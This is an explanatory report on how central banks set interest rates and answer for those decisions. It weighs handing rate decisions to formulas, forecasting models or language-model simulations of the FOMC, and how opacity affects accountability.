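# Democratic accountability when opaque algorithms make economic decisions such as setting interest rates

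## How interest rates are set and who answers for them

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 per cent. The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets to influence borrowing, spending and inflation. In the US, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets this rate. It has twelve voting members, none of them elected by the public, and is led by the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh. The members voted 12–0 for the rise, as the Federal Reserve (2026) announced the same day. At the end of October they voted 10–2 to keep the rate unchanged, according to Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026). The rate was still the same in early December, and markets had priced in another quarter-point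 rise at the meeting of 8–9 December, the trade journalist Once (2026) reported in *Fed rate hike all but certain*.

In most democracies, roughly speaking, elected politicians define the central bank's purpose, unelected experts make monetary policy decisions, and those experts then have to explain them. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades over whether this is democratic enough. The argument changes if the decision passes from a committee to an algorithm that its overseers cannot understand. No central bank is publicly known to have let an artificial intelligence (AI) system set interest rates. The Fed's announced work on AI concerns its possible effects on the economy. In November 2026, the newspaper Mint reported that Fed staff had begun to model these effects, including scenarios in which AI displaces workers.

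An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output, such as a rule that raises the policy rate by a set amount whenever inflation passes 3 per cent. Machine learning produces such a procedure by having a computer adjust a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit many examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which enables it to answer questions and draft analysis.

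### From the policy rate to a household's budget

Commercial banks hold accounts at the central bank and use the balances, called reserves, to settle large payments. The Fed steers the rate at which banks lend reserves to each other overnight. Few people borrow at that rate, but it sets the cost of money for the institutions that lend to everyone else. When it rises, banks charge more for loans. Households put off buying houses and cars, and firms put off building and hiring. When spending falls, it is harder for sellers to raise prices and for workers to win large pay rises, so inflation slows. Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* reported the early part of this chain in October, after mortgage rates and other borrowing costs had risen in the preceding months.

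The policy rate only loosely determines rates on long-term loans, because lenders set those according to where they expect the policy rate to go. In the weeks before the September decision, yields on US government debt of two to ten years' maturity rose by around 35 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point), according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Part of that rise came from investors expecting higher policy rates. After the announcement, the ten-year yield moved by only 2 basis points, according to *US Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026), a report from the Chinese state-run outlet Global Times. So a central bank's words, and people's beliefs about how it will behave, affect long-term rates before any vote.

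A hypothetical household owes $300,000 on a 30-year variable-rate mortgage, and its rate follows the policy rate exactly. At 6 per cent, the monthly payment is about $1,799. A quarter-point rise increases it to $1,847, which adds $582 a year. A full-point rise increases it to $1,996, which adds $2,367 a year. A retired couple with $100,000 in a savings account gains $250 a year from the quarter-point rise and $1,000 from the full-point rise, provided their bank passes it on. They also benefit if inflation falls, because their savings keep more of their value. A third household, with a fixed-rate mortgage, pays the same until it moves or refinances, but it could lose income sooner if one of its members works for a builder whose sales fall.

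The same decision therefore takes from some people and gives to others, and central bankers know it. The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023* reported that the Bank raised its policy rate, Bank Rate, to 4 per cent in November 2026 even though the rise would cost businesses and many homeowners more. Warsh told reporters in October that he saw no need to "throw people out of work" to bring inflation down, which is a hope about whom the policy will hurt. Other tools also have distributive effects. In *Central Banks*, the political theorist van 't Klooster (2025) cites an estimate that quantitative easing, the practice of buying bonds with newly created money to push down long-term rates, added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and an average of £350,000 to that of the richest tenth.

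### Why legislatures give the decision away

Legislatures leave interest rates to specialists partly because they have a budget to pass and many other subjects to deal with, and cannot write down in advance the right response to every shock. Specialists can meet every few weeks and read the data. But these reasons could also apply to defence or health, where ministers keep the final word. The argument specific to money is based on time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if its maker will want to abandon it once other people have relied on it. Van 't Klooster traces the argument to a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott.

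Suppose a government controls the policy rate and has promised low inflation. Unions and firms believe the promise and set next year's wages and prices to match. If the government then cuts the rate before an election, spending picks up and firms' prices rise faster than the wages they have already agreed to, so they hire more workers. Unemployment falls in time for the vote, and most of the inflation arrives afterwards. But unions and firms can see this coming, so they stop believing the promise and build higher inflation into their contracts from the start. The government must then either keep inflation low and cause a slump, because wages are already rising too fast, or accept the higher inflation with no extra jobs, which is the easier choice in an election year.

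A stripped-down version of the textbook model makes the result exact. Let π be inflation above the target, πᵉ the amount the public expects, and b the value the government places on the jobs that surprise inflation brings. Its loss function, a formula that says how bad each outcome is, can be written as

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ).

Once contracts have fixed πᵉ, the government minimises its loss where π − b = 0, so it chooses π = b. The public can work this out, so πᵉ = b too. The surprise is then zero, employment does not rise, and the loss is ½b². With b = 3, for example, inflation is three points above target with no gain in jobs. If the government could bind itself to π = 0, and the public believed it, the loss would be zero. One way for the government to bind itself is to hand the rate to officials who do not face election and whose mandate (the goals the law gives them) is stable prices.

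The argument follows from its premises, but one of them is that looser monetary policy never produces a lasting rise in employment. Van 't Klooster points to research suggesting that how a central bank handles a recession affects jobs and wages long afterwards. If that is right, the officials are deciding matters that the model leaves out, and a body that cares only about inflation could be too willing to let a recession continue.

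The historical evidence for central bank independence is not decisive. British inflation has averaged 2.5 per cent since the Bank of England gained control of rates in 1997, against 7.3 per cent over the previous thirty years, according to parliamentary committee figures in ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026). But the earlier period includes the oil shocks of the 1970s, and inflation had already come down by the mid-1990s, when the chancellor still set rates. The Bank accepts that inflation has been well above target for much of the past five years. Good comparisons are hard to find because few advanced economies still let ministers set rates. Van 't Klooster adds that central bank researchers, who are reluctant to question independence, wrote most of the literature on it.

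The United States in 2026 offers an example of this temptation. President Trump was calling for cuts, and in early September he threatened to stop trade with countries that run surpluses with the US if the Fed did not deliver them, Global Times reported. The committee raised the rate anyway, seven weeks before the midterm elections. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was about 3.6 per cent against a goal of 2, and unemployment was 4.1 per cent, according to Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*. It is hard to imagine a minister in the president's cabinet doing the same. The committee's motives are harder to judge from outside in October, when it held the rate six days before the vote, as Gioino (2026) noted in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. Warsh said that the committee wanted more information,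 while two members wanted a rise at once. Both positions are compatible with the data. A suspicious observer could read the hold as caution about the election, though nothing on the public record establishes that.

### Who chooses the goal and who chooses the rate

A central bank has goal independence if it can choose its own objective, and instrument independence if it can only decide how to reach an objective set by others. The usual democratic defence of central banks, which van 't Klooster associates above all with the former central banker Paul Tucker, relies on instrument independence, with politicians making the value judgements and officials looking for the most efficient means.

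The Bank of England fits this description most closely. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury must specify at least once a year what price stability means. Chancellor John Healey did so in October 2026 by confirming the target of 2 per cent consumer price inflation (ABC Money, *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target*, 2026). The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee then sets Bank Rate.

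In the US, Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The statute sets no numerical targets and gives no instruction for when these aims conflict. The Fed itself chose the 2 per cent inflation target, and its officials debate from meeting to meeting what counts as maximum employment. The Fed therefore has instrument independence and considerable goal independence.

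The European Central Bank (ECB) sets rates for the countries that use the euro. The European Union's treaties make price stability its primary objective but leave the ECB to define it, and the ECB reviewed and restated its target in 2021. Van 't Klooster observes that elected governments typically have no say in such reviews. The ECB's Governing Council can also adopt new methods of monetary control by a two-thirds majority. The ECB's main rate, which it pays on banks' deposits, stood at 2.50 per cent after a rise on 10 September 2026, according to Uría (2026) in *Fed raises interest rates by 0.25 percentage points*.

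Even a precise goal does not determine the interest rate. In July 2026 the members of the FOMC had the same mandate and data but split 9–3 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The three dissenters wanted the rise that the whole committee voted for seven weeks later. The Bank of England has suggested that its remit can be read as allowing almost complete discretion when inflation is near target and shocks are small. Committees have to judge how long a shock will last and how much unemployment is worth risking to shorten it, and any replacement, human or not, would have to make the same judgments.

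### How central bankers answer for their decisions

Decision-makers are accountable when they must inform and answer to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. In 1962, Milton Friedman thought central bank independence would weaken accountability because governments and central banks could blame each other. He had read the Fed's annual reports from 1913 onwards and noticed that their writers called monetary policy a powerful weapon in good years and one limited tool among many in bad years. Legislatures and central banks have tried to counter this tendency to avoid blame through the channels described below.

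- Elected politicians have a hand in appointments. The US president nominates the Fed's governors and the Senate confirms them, although the regional Fed presidents who also vote reach their posts by another route. In Britain ministers dominate the choice of committee members, with a discretion that the Bank calls somewhat less usual among major advanced economies. The choice matters for policy: a study of twenty central banks that van 't Klooster cites found that officials with a background in finance preferred higher rates.

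- Terms are long and fixed, fourteen years for a full term as a Fed governor, and in most systems only serious misconduct justifies dismissal. This protects officials from pressure, and it also means that a government unhappy with their decisions must usually wait for a vacancy. Trump has tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, before her term ends.

- Central banks publish votes, minutes and forecasts. The October minutes, as described by Cohen, in *Savers and borrowers face more Fed rate hikes, minutes show*, revealed that almost all participants expected further rises, which the 10–2 vote alone would have hidden. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November set out the two judgements behind an 8–1 vote and a forecast that inflation would reach around 5 per cent by the middle of 2027. Anyone can later check that forecast against what happened.

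- Legislators hold hearings. The Fed's chair appears before committees of Congress twice a year, the ECB's president regularly before the European Parliament, and the Bank of England's governor before the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons. That committee opened an inquiry in September 2026 into whether independence itself still serves its purpose. How much members get out of a technical witness is a separate matter.

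- In Britain the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point away from target, explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it, under the rule stated in the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026). In April 2026, after inflation had reached 3.3 per cent, the governor, Bailey (2026), wrote that this was 0.3 percentage points more than the Bank had expected in February, and that dearer motor fuel accounted for most of the overshoot. The chancellor's answer, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), carries the same date. The letter compels an explanation and attaches no penalty. Nor is its frequency a good measure of anyone's skill: in 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be that far off target perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of the time, yet the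 first letter came only after ten calm years.

- The legislature can change the law. Parliament or Congress could rewrite the mandate, or take the rate decision back, by ordinary statute, and some statutes also provide for an emergency override. The ECB's mandate is far harder to reach, since amending the treaties takes the agreement of every member state. For van 't Klooster this last power carries most of the democratic weight: how much discretion unelected officials should have is itself a political question, and legislatures exist to settle such questions.

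## How much of the decision can be handed to a machine

Delegation means giving another person, body or system the authority to take a decision that one could take oneself. It comes in degrees. Suppose a rate-setting committee of twelve has a computer model whose latest run points towards a quarter-point rise. The law, or the committee itself, could give that model any of four roles:

1. The model supplies a forecast. It puts next year's inflation at 2.8 per cent, say, and the members decide what to do about it.
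2. The model supplies a recommendation. Its output is a policy rate, which has no effect unless the members vote for it.
3. The model supplies a default. Its rate takes effect unless the members vote to reverse it.
4. The model has the decision. Its rate takes effect without a further human decision, which makes this binding delegation. People can still change the model or repeal the law behind it, but they no longer pass judgement on each rate.

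A committee may vote on an algorithm's choice of interest rate whether that choice is a recommendation or a default, but a tied vote has opposite results in the two cases. If twelve members split 6–6 on a recommended rise, the motion to adopt it fails and the policy rate stays where it is. If the rise is the default, the same split defeats the motion to stop it, and borrowers pay more. A law could make the default even harder to overturn by requiring eight votes for a reversal, or by giving members only an hour to organise one.

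The type of output a model produces also matters. A committee member who reads a forecast of 2.8 per cent inflation still has to judge whether lowering it is worth putting jobs at risk. If the output is a policy rate, whoever designed the model has already made that judgement, knowingly or not. Even a forecast can effectively determine the rate if members stop questioning it.

### Formulas and learned models

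How much a committee hands over is a separate matter from whether anyone can follow the machine. A published formula could bind a central bank completely and still be open to any voter with a calculator. The best-known candidate comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor, who proposed it in 1993:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y.

Here i is the policy rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its potential. Potential output is roughly what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The first 2 is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that Taylor assumed for an economy in balance. The 2 in the brackets is the inflation target.

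With inflation at 3 per cent and output 1 per cent below potential, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5 per cent. If inflation rises to 4 per cent and nothing else changes, it gives 6.5 per cent. The policy rate rises by 1.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, and this restrains spending.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are open to dispute. Nobody can observe potential output directly. If statisticians later decide that output was 1 per cent above potential rather than 1 per cent below, the right answer in the example was 6 per cent, not 5. The first 2 in the formula, the real interest rate at which the economy balances, is also an estimate. With inflation at about 3.6 per cent, the figure Warsh cited in September 2026, and output assumed to be at potential, the rule gives 6.4 per cent, around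 two and a half points above the range the FOMC chose that day. If the economy now balances at a real rate of 1 per cent, the rule gives 5.4. Either the committee was far too lenient or the rule needs new constants, but the two sides can at least see which number they disagree about.

A critic can dispute a weight of 0.5 in a simple interest-rate rule, but few of a learned model's thousands or billions of fitted numbers mean anything on their own. This is the main reason overseers find such models hard to follow.

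### Friedman's computer and the bills in Congress

The wish to take discretion away from central bankers is much older than machine learning. Milton Friedman wanted the law to fix the growth of the money supply at a constant rate, somewhere between 3 and 5 per cent a year, regardless of economic conditions. He liked to say that a computer could then replace the Fed. In this report's terms, he was proposing binding delegation to a very short formula.

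His reasoning rested on the quantity theory of money, which in growth rates amounts to

money growth + velocity growth ≈ inflation + output growth.

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands. If money grows by 4 per cent, output by 3 per cent and velocity not at all, inflation is about 1 per cent. The rule works poorly when velocity changes. If velocity instead falls by 5 per cent because people hold more of their money in the bank, total spending shrinks by about 1 per cent, and a central bank bound by the rule is not allowed to respond. Velocity departed from its old trend in the early 1980s, after deregulation let American banks pay interest on accounts that people also used for payments. The Fed, which had been experimenting with money targets since 1979, stopped relying on them.

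The committee that followed used its judgement and did well for a time. Friedman said "I'm baffled" when asked to explain the Fed's better results under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006, according to The Nation's *The Federal Reserve's Growing Power*. A good run under discretion counts against the claim that officials left to themselves will reliably set policy badly, though it doesn't prove that a rule would have done worse.

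Later bills in Congress were less demanding. The House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act in 2015 and a similar provision inside a larger banking bill in 2017. Both would have required the FOMC to publish a rule of its own choosing for the policy rate, compare it with a reference rule (Taylor's formula, written out in words), and explain the differences. Congress's auditors would have checked compliance. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, opposed the 2015 bill, and the Senate passed neither.

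Under the bills, the committee would still have voted on every rate, and it could have departed from its rule if it gave reasons. Supporters spoke of a rules-based Fed and opponents of tying its hands, but on the scale above the rule would have been a recommendation with a duty to explain. The bills would also have given legislators a specific number to ask about at hearings, which they currently lack.

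### What central banks hand over now

The clearest example of a machine-learning model in regular use is at the ECB. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, ECB blog, 21 April 2026) describes a model that has been one of the bank's tools for preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. It forecasts inflation from 60 variables covering inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions.

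The technique is a quantile regression forest. A decision tree sorts past periods by yes-or-no questions, such as whether wage growth was above 3 per cent, until each branch holds a few similar periods. A forest combines many such trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. The quantile version keeps the spread of outcomes in the branches that match current conditions, so it yields a range as well as a central forecast. The range in the ECB's chart runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile, so inflation should fall inside it about two times in three.

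ECB staff use the range to check their official projections. If a projection is near the bottom of the range or below it, they treat this as a warning that inflation could be higher than projected. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, was mostly or entirely above the projection. Core inflation then exceeded the projection by 0.2 percentage points in both quarters. The projections were more accurate when they were closer to the middle of the range.

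This result is encouraging, though it covers only four quarters and comes from the ECB's own staff. They also updated the model's forecasts several times each quarter, while the official projections appear only once, so some of the model's advantage may come from fresher data. The model produces a forecast, and the Governing Council still has to decide whether a likely overshoot of 0.2 points calls for a higher rate. Arce and colleagues expect such tools to increasingly inform those decisions, and they note that a model that captures more of the economy's behaviour may reduce the need for expert judgement.

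The Fed under Kevin Warsh is publicly enthusiastic about AI. In October 2026 he said that it would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy", according to a reporter's post cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026). He meant that it would improve forecasting. Economists now "torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend in inflation, he said, but soon they would not have to. In July he had told Congress about a task force on new data sources and methods, in testimony published by the Federal Reserve. Axios reported in August that he has also built two AI bots that apply the thinking of the last century's great economists to current conditions. All of this would improve what the committee reads before it votes, without giving a machine a vote.

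### A committee made of language models

The most detailed attempt to reproduce the rate decision itself is *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), which simulates the FOMC with twelve copies of GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. Each copy received a persona based on a real committee member, including a biography, known policy leanings and recent speeches. It also received the economic data available at the time, regional reports and the previous policy statement. Each copy then produced a recommended policy rate and a confidence level.

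The program turns that confidence into a number. If c is the confidence score, the uncertainty around a member's preferred rate is

σ = 25 × (1 − c)/c basis points.

A simulated member who is 80 per cent confident has an uncertainty, σ, of about 6 basis points, and one who is 50 per cent confident has a σ of 25. When a member receives a colleague's argument, the program averages the two views, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. If the argument points to a rate 25 basis points higher, with an uncertainty of 25, the less confident member moves up by 12.5 basis points and the more confident one by about 1.5.

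The meeting follows the real one fairly closely. The chair names the main problem without revealing a preferred rate. Members then assess the economy, junior members first, and name a rate only in a second round. The chair then proposes a rate and the members vote. If a majority votes against it, the median of the members' preferred rates is adopted.

Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this procedure for 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. The simulated rate differed from the real one by an average of 8.3 basis points. It came within 25 basis points of the real rate in 94 per cent of meetings and matched its direction (rise, cut or hold) in 91 per cent.

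The program starts each meeting from the actual rate after the previous one, and the Fed left the rate alone in 144 of the 218 meetings, so always guessing "no change" would have given an average error of only 12.6 basis points. The 74 meetings at which the Fed changed the rate are a better test. At those, the program missed by an average of 12.8 basis points, against 37 for the no-change guess, and got the direction right 92 per cent of the time. It did worst in the rapid rate rises of 2022 and 2023, with an average error of 22.6 basis points, because it kept producing half-point steps while the Fed was taking three-quarter-point ones.

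A language model trained on decades of financial news might simply be repeating what it has read. This is a serious concern, because GPT-4o correctly stated 97 per cent of past decisions when the researchers gave it no data. They offer two pieces of evidence against it. First, the average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for the 22 meetings after, and the difference is well within chance. Second, nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could state correctly when asked, including the emergency cut of March 2020, and a model that was only copying would have got those right.

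I find the second piece more persuasive than the first, since 22 meetings are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The program did worse when forecasting meetings in advance. In April 2026 the researchers recorded predictions for that month's meeting and for June's. One was for a cut and the other for a rise, but the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version of the program gets both right, but only in hindsight, as the researchers acknowledge. They also simulated the July meeting with early-July data, as the baseline for an experiment. The simulated committee settled on 3.81 per cent, while the real one held at 3.50 to 3.75 per cent.

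### What moved the simulated committee

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. In the first experiment, the president wanted a rate one percentage point lower and had secretly captured the chair, whose proposal reflected some or all of that demand. When the chair adopted half or more of it, at least ten of the eleven other simulated members voted against the proposal, and the rate was set by the median rule instead. Even when the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted, the resulting rate was 3.80 per cent, compared with 3.81 without any pressure.

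When the president's demand was public and every member knew of it, the final rate fell by about 10 basis points more than under secret pressure, although the announcement contained no economic news. A public demand for a full-point rise pushed the rate up by about 11.5 basis points. Voting rules don't protect against this pressure, because it shifted the members' own preferences. Kazinnik and Sinclair compare it to Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed before the 1972 election, which they believe worked more by changing beliefs than by imposing a rate. The experiment is direct evidence only about GPT-4o, but it shows that a language model setting rates can shift towards a politician's demand because the demand is in its input.

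Committee membership affected the rate most. In a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, the researchers replaced four of the twelve members with historical hawks, who worry more about inflation, or with doves, who worry more about jobs. After four meetings the hawkish committee had the rate at 4.06 per cent and the dovish one at 2.38, a gap of 168 basis points on identical data. A rise of that size from 6 per cent would add about $336 a month to the payments of the household with the $300,000 variable-rate mortgage. Changing the chair moved the rate by around 2 basis points, and replacing the Fed's dual mandate with a strict inflation target moved it by about 6 per meeting.

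The mandate's small effect is a concern for anyone hoping to control such a system by legislating its goals. The paper's explanation is that the Fed moves gradually, which limits how much any objective can affect the decision at one meeting. Another possibility is that the personas, which are full of each member's past opinions, outweigh the instruction. In either case, whoever writes the personas has a power close to that of appointing the members.

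In the simulation, discussion increased agreement but did not make forecasts more accurate. The average error was 8.3 basis points with discussion and 8.0 without it. Removing the round on the economy or the chair's opening remarks raised dissent by roughly 40 per cent.

### Predicting the Fed and improving on it

The backtest measures how closely the simulation matches what the Fed did, so a program that repeated all the committee's mistakes would get a perfect score. In January 2022, with US inflation at its highest in about four decades, the FOMC left its rate near zero. The simulated committee's rate was about 30 basis points higher, which the backtest counts as an error, even though many economists now think the Fed was too late in raising rates.

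The same problem affects the comparison with the Taylor rule, which missed the Fed's decisions by about 40 basis points on average. The rule forecasts those decisions poorly, but Taylor meant it as a guide to good policy, and he has argued that the Fed's departure from it in the early 2000s contributed to the housing boom.

To show that a machine would choose better, researchers would have to know how inflation and employment would have turned out at the machine's rate. Nobody observes this, so they would need a model of the economy, and the verdict would depend on that model. They would also need a way to rank the outcomes. Take the loss function

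L = (π − 2)² + λy²,

where λ is the weight on keeping output near its potential. One policy leaves inflation at 3 per cent with output at potential, for a loss of 1. Another brings inflation to 2 per cent but leaves output 2 per cent below potential, for a loss of 4λ. The first is better if λ is above 0.25 and the second if it is below. No quantity of data can say which λ is right, because it expresses how much unemployment a society will accept for lower inflation.

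The backtest also differs from real use because it starts every meeting from the rate and statement that humans chose, so the machine's errors don't carry over to the next meeting. A machine with binding authority would start from its own previous decision, and its errors could build up.

### The case for handing over more

Some people think the time for binding delegation has come anyway. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Greenspan, wrote in a November 2026 New York Times essay, *Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots*, that "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come" and proposed calling the system Milton. Fitzgerald (2026), who has argued for a bot at the Fed for most of two decades, quotes the passage with delight in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*.

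The strongest argument for handing the decision to a machine is freedom from political pressure. A machine that cannot be persuaded removes the temptation behind the time-inconsistency problem, provided the public believes that nobody will reprogram it. Human committees think about elections. Adam Posen, a former Bank of England rate-setter, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Central Banks in a Bind* at the start of October that the Fed was well behind on inflation, but he thought it would be fine for the committee to wait until December to avoid raising rates too close to the midterms. A formula that uses only inflation and output would not take the election date into account.

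The simulated public campaign suggests that political pressure can still reach a language model through news in its inputs. With any machine, the pressure can also shift to the people who choose its constants or training data. Shielding those people completely from that pressure would strengthen the promise of low inflation, but it would also weaken the legislature's power to change course.

Another attraction of using a machine is consistency. If swapping four members can move the rate by more than a point and a half, borrowers' payments depend heavily on who holds a seat. A formula always gives the same answer to the same data, but a language model may not. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulations, the simulated Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, favoured a cut in some runs and a hold in others, depending on which indicators featured in its reasoning. Engineers can make a model's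 output repeatable, but the answer may still change when someone rewords the instructions.

Speed is another argument for using a machine. Inflation figures arrive weeks late and employment figures are revised months afterwards, so central banks sometimes act too late, as Mint's *How AI could improve economic policymaking* argued in June. A machine could take in new data every day. This is a good argument for better forecasts but a weaker one for binding delegation, because a committee can call an emergency meeting, as the FOMC did in March 2020, and a machine that reacts at once to a first estimate will also react to the errors in it.

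### When the past stops being a guide

A learned model finds patterns in past data, and monetary policy matters most when those patterns are breaking. The velocity of money broke from its pattern in the 1980s, and AI may be causing another break now. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports from a Fed conference in November that Warsh expects AI to let the economy grow faster without more inflation, while many of his colleagues say that building data centres is pushing up the prices of chips, electricity and copper. A higher rate is the standard remedy for inflation caused by too much spending, but if the cause is a temporary reorganisation of production, a higher rate could choke off the investment that would later bring prices down. Fair Observer's *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026) argues that the two causes may be almost impossible to tell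 apart while the change is under way.

Handing the decision to a machine could also change the economic patterns it learned from. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under one policy can fail under the next. People set every interest rate in a model's training data. Once firms and investors knew that a machine was choosing the rate, they would study it, and might set prices or place bets in ways not found in the data.

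Human officials face the same novelty and don't handle it especially well. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* reports that earlier in 2026 the Fed saw no chance that it would raise its rate that year, and cites this as a reason to give officials less discretion. It also notes that credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of about ten. But a fixed rule doesn't remove that uncertainty, because potential output is one of the Taylor rule's inputs. A committee can decide that an old relationship no longer holds, act on that before the data confirm it, and defend the choice in public, though it may be wrong. A machine could do something similar only if its designers had foreseen the need or if people could step in. If people can step in on each decision, the machine only sets a default, and the delegation isn't binding.

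The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, encourages them to use AI for gathering data, forecasting and supervising banks, but wants interest rates to be set by officials who can be held accountable. The economist Jon Danielsson makes the related point that nobody can punish an AI system for a bad decision. Despite his enthusiasm, Warsh said in his speech at the November conference that machines cannot replace human judgement or responsibility and that the decision-makers must be human, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Fed'den 3 aşamalı yapay zeka senaryosu*.

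That principle rules out binding delegation and clearly allows forecasts and recommendations. It is less clear on defaults, where the machine's rate takes effect unless officials vote it down. Twelve officials would formally keep the decision in human hands even if the rate stood only because they could not find seven votes against it.

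## What makes a decision-maker opaque

Officials who can vote down an algorithm's rate still need a way to tell when it is wrong. A system is opaque, or a black box, when its overseers cannot follow how it gets from inputs to a decision well enough to judge it. The BIS official Tao Zhang (2025) said in *Artificial intelligence and central banks* that many AI models fit this description, which makes them hard to use for monetary policy decisions. He singled out proprietary models. Publication would end a company's secrecy, but it would not help with a model that nobody can follow even with every number disclosed.

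### Secrecy, training and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret, the overseer may lack the training to read the code or mathematics, or the system may be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

Suppose a central bank follows a simple formula and keeps its constants secret. Outsiders know only that the policy rate is

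i = a + bπ + cy,

where π is inflation and y is the output gap. Three decisions are enough to expose it. With output 1 per cent below potential, the bank sets 5 per cent when inflation is 3 and 6.5 per cent when inflation is 4, so b is 1.5. With inflation at 3 and output 1 per cent above potential, it sets 6 per cent, so c is 0.5 and a must be 1. This is the Taylor rule again. Secrecy protects a formula this short only if the bank departs from it or outsiders don't know which figures went in.

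A published formula can still be opaque because few people have the training to understand it. Anyone can download FRB/US, one of the Fed's main models of the American economy, but it has hundreds of equations that most legislators would not understand. An economist can interpret them on a legislator's behalf. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) writes that for people to justifiably rely on experts in this way, somebody must understand each part, and institutions must be able to check the experts' performance and impose consequences. Patients trust doctors under the same conditions.

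A neural network is harder to understand, even when it is fully disclosed. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fitted numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as turning negative sums into zero, and passes the results to the next layer. A small network with 60 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output, the policy rate, has 16,301 fitted numbers. An economist could calculate its rate by hand and still be unable to say why it was 4 per cent and not 3.5, because no single number stands for concern about unemployment. Burrell similarly found that a network for recognising handwritten digits did not break the task into parts that a person would look for, such as a loop or a horizontal bar.

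This kind of complexity may not be permanent. Researchers have found some recognisable features inside large models, as Brunnermeier notes, but they cannot yet reliably explain why a model made a particular complex decision. A central bank that rented a language model from a technology company would probably face three obstacles at once: trade secrecy, a shortage of staff able to examine the model, and a network that even its developers cannot fully explain.

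### The committee is hard to read too

Human minds are also opaque. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan asked whether people's decisions are any easier to explain than AI's. There is evidence that they are not. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured those on the right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

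A committee can also be opaque because it keeps its deliberations secret. The FOMC's minutes come out three weeks after a meeting and summarise the discussion without attaching names to most views. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, members' individual forecasts and the lightly edited transcripts come out about five years later, with a few confidential passages about foreigners removed. The Fed releases a full calendar year of transcripts at once, as the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* explains, so those from early in the year are delayed longer. The transcripts for 2020 came out in January 2026, nearly six years after that year's first meeting.

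The Fed's 2020 transcripts show that officials broadly agreed late that year to focus on the job market, which may have made the Fed slow to respond to the inflation of 2021, according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026). Congress might have wanted this information sooner. When the transcripts became public, Jerome Powell had only about four months left as chair.

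The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* defends the delay in publishing transcripts as a way to keep discussion candid, and adds that the few other large central banks that publish them wait longer. In 2017, when the Fed last updated that page, the wait was eight years at the Bank of England, ten at the Bank of Japan and twenty at the ECB.

Publishing transcripts changes how officials talk. The Fed agreed to release its transcripts in the 1990s, under pressure from Congress. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data afterwards, but they debated less with their colleagues. The researchers judged the gain in preparation to be somewhat larger than the loss in debate, which weakens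 the Fed's defence of secrecy but doesn't refute it.

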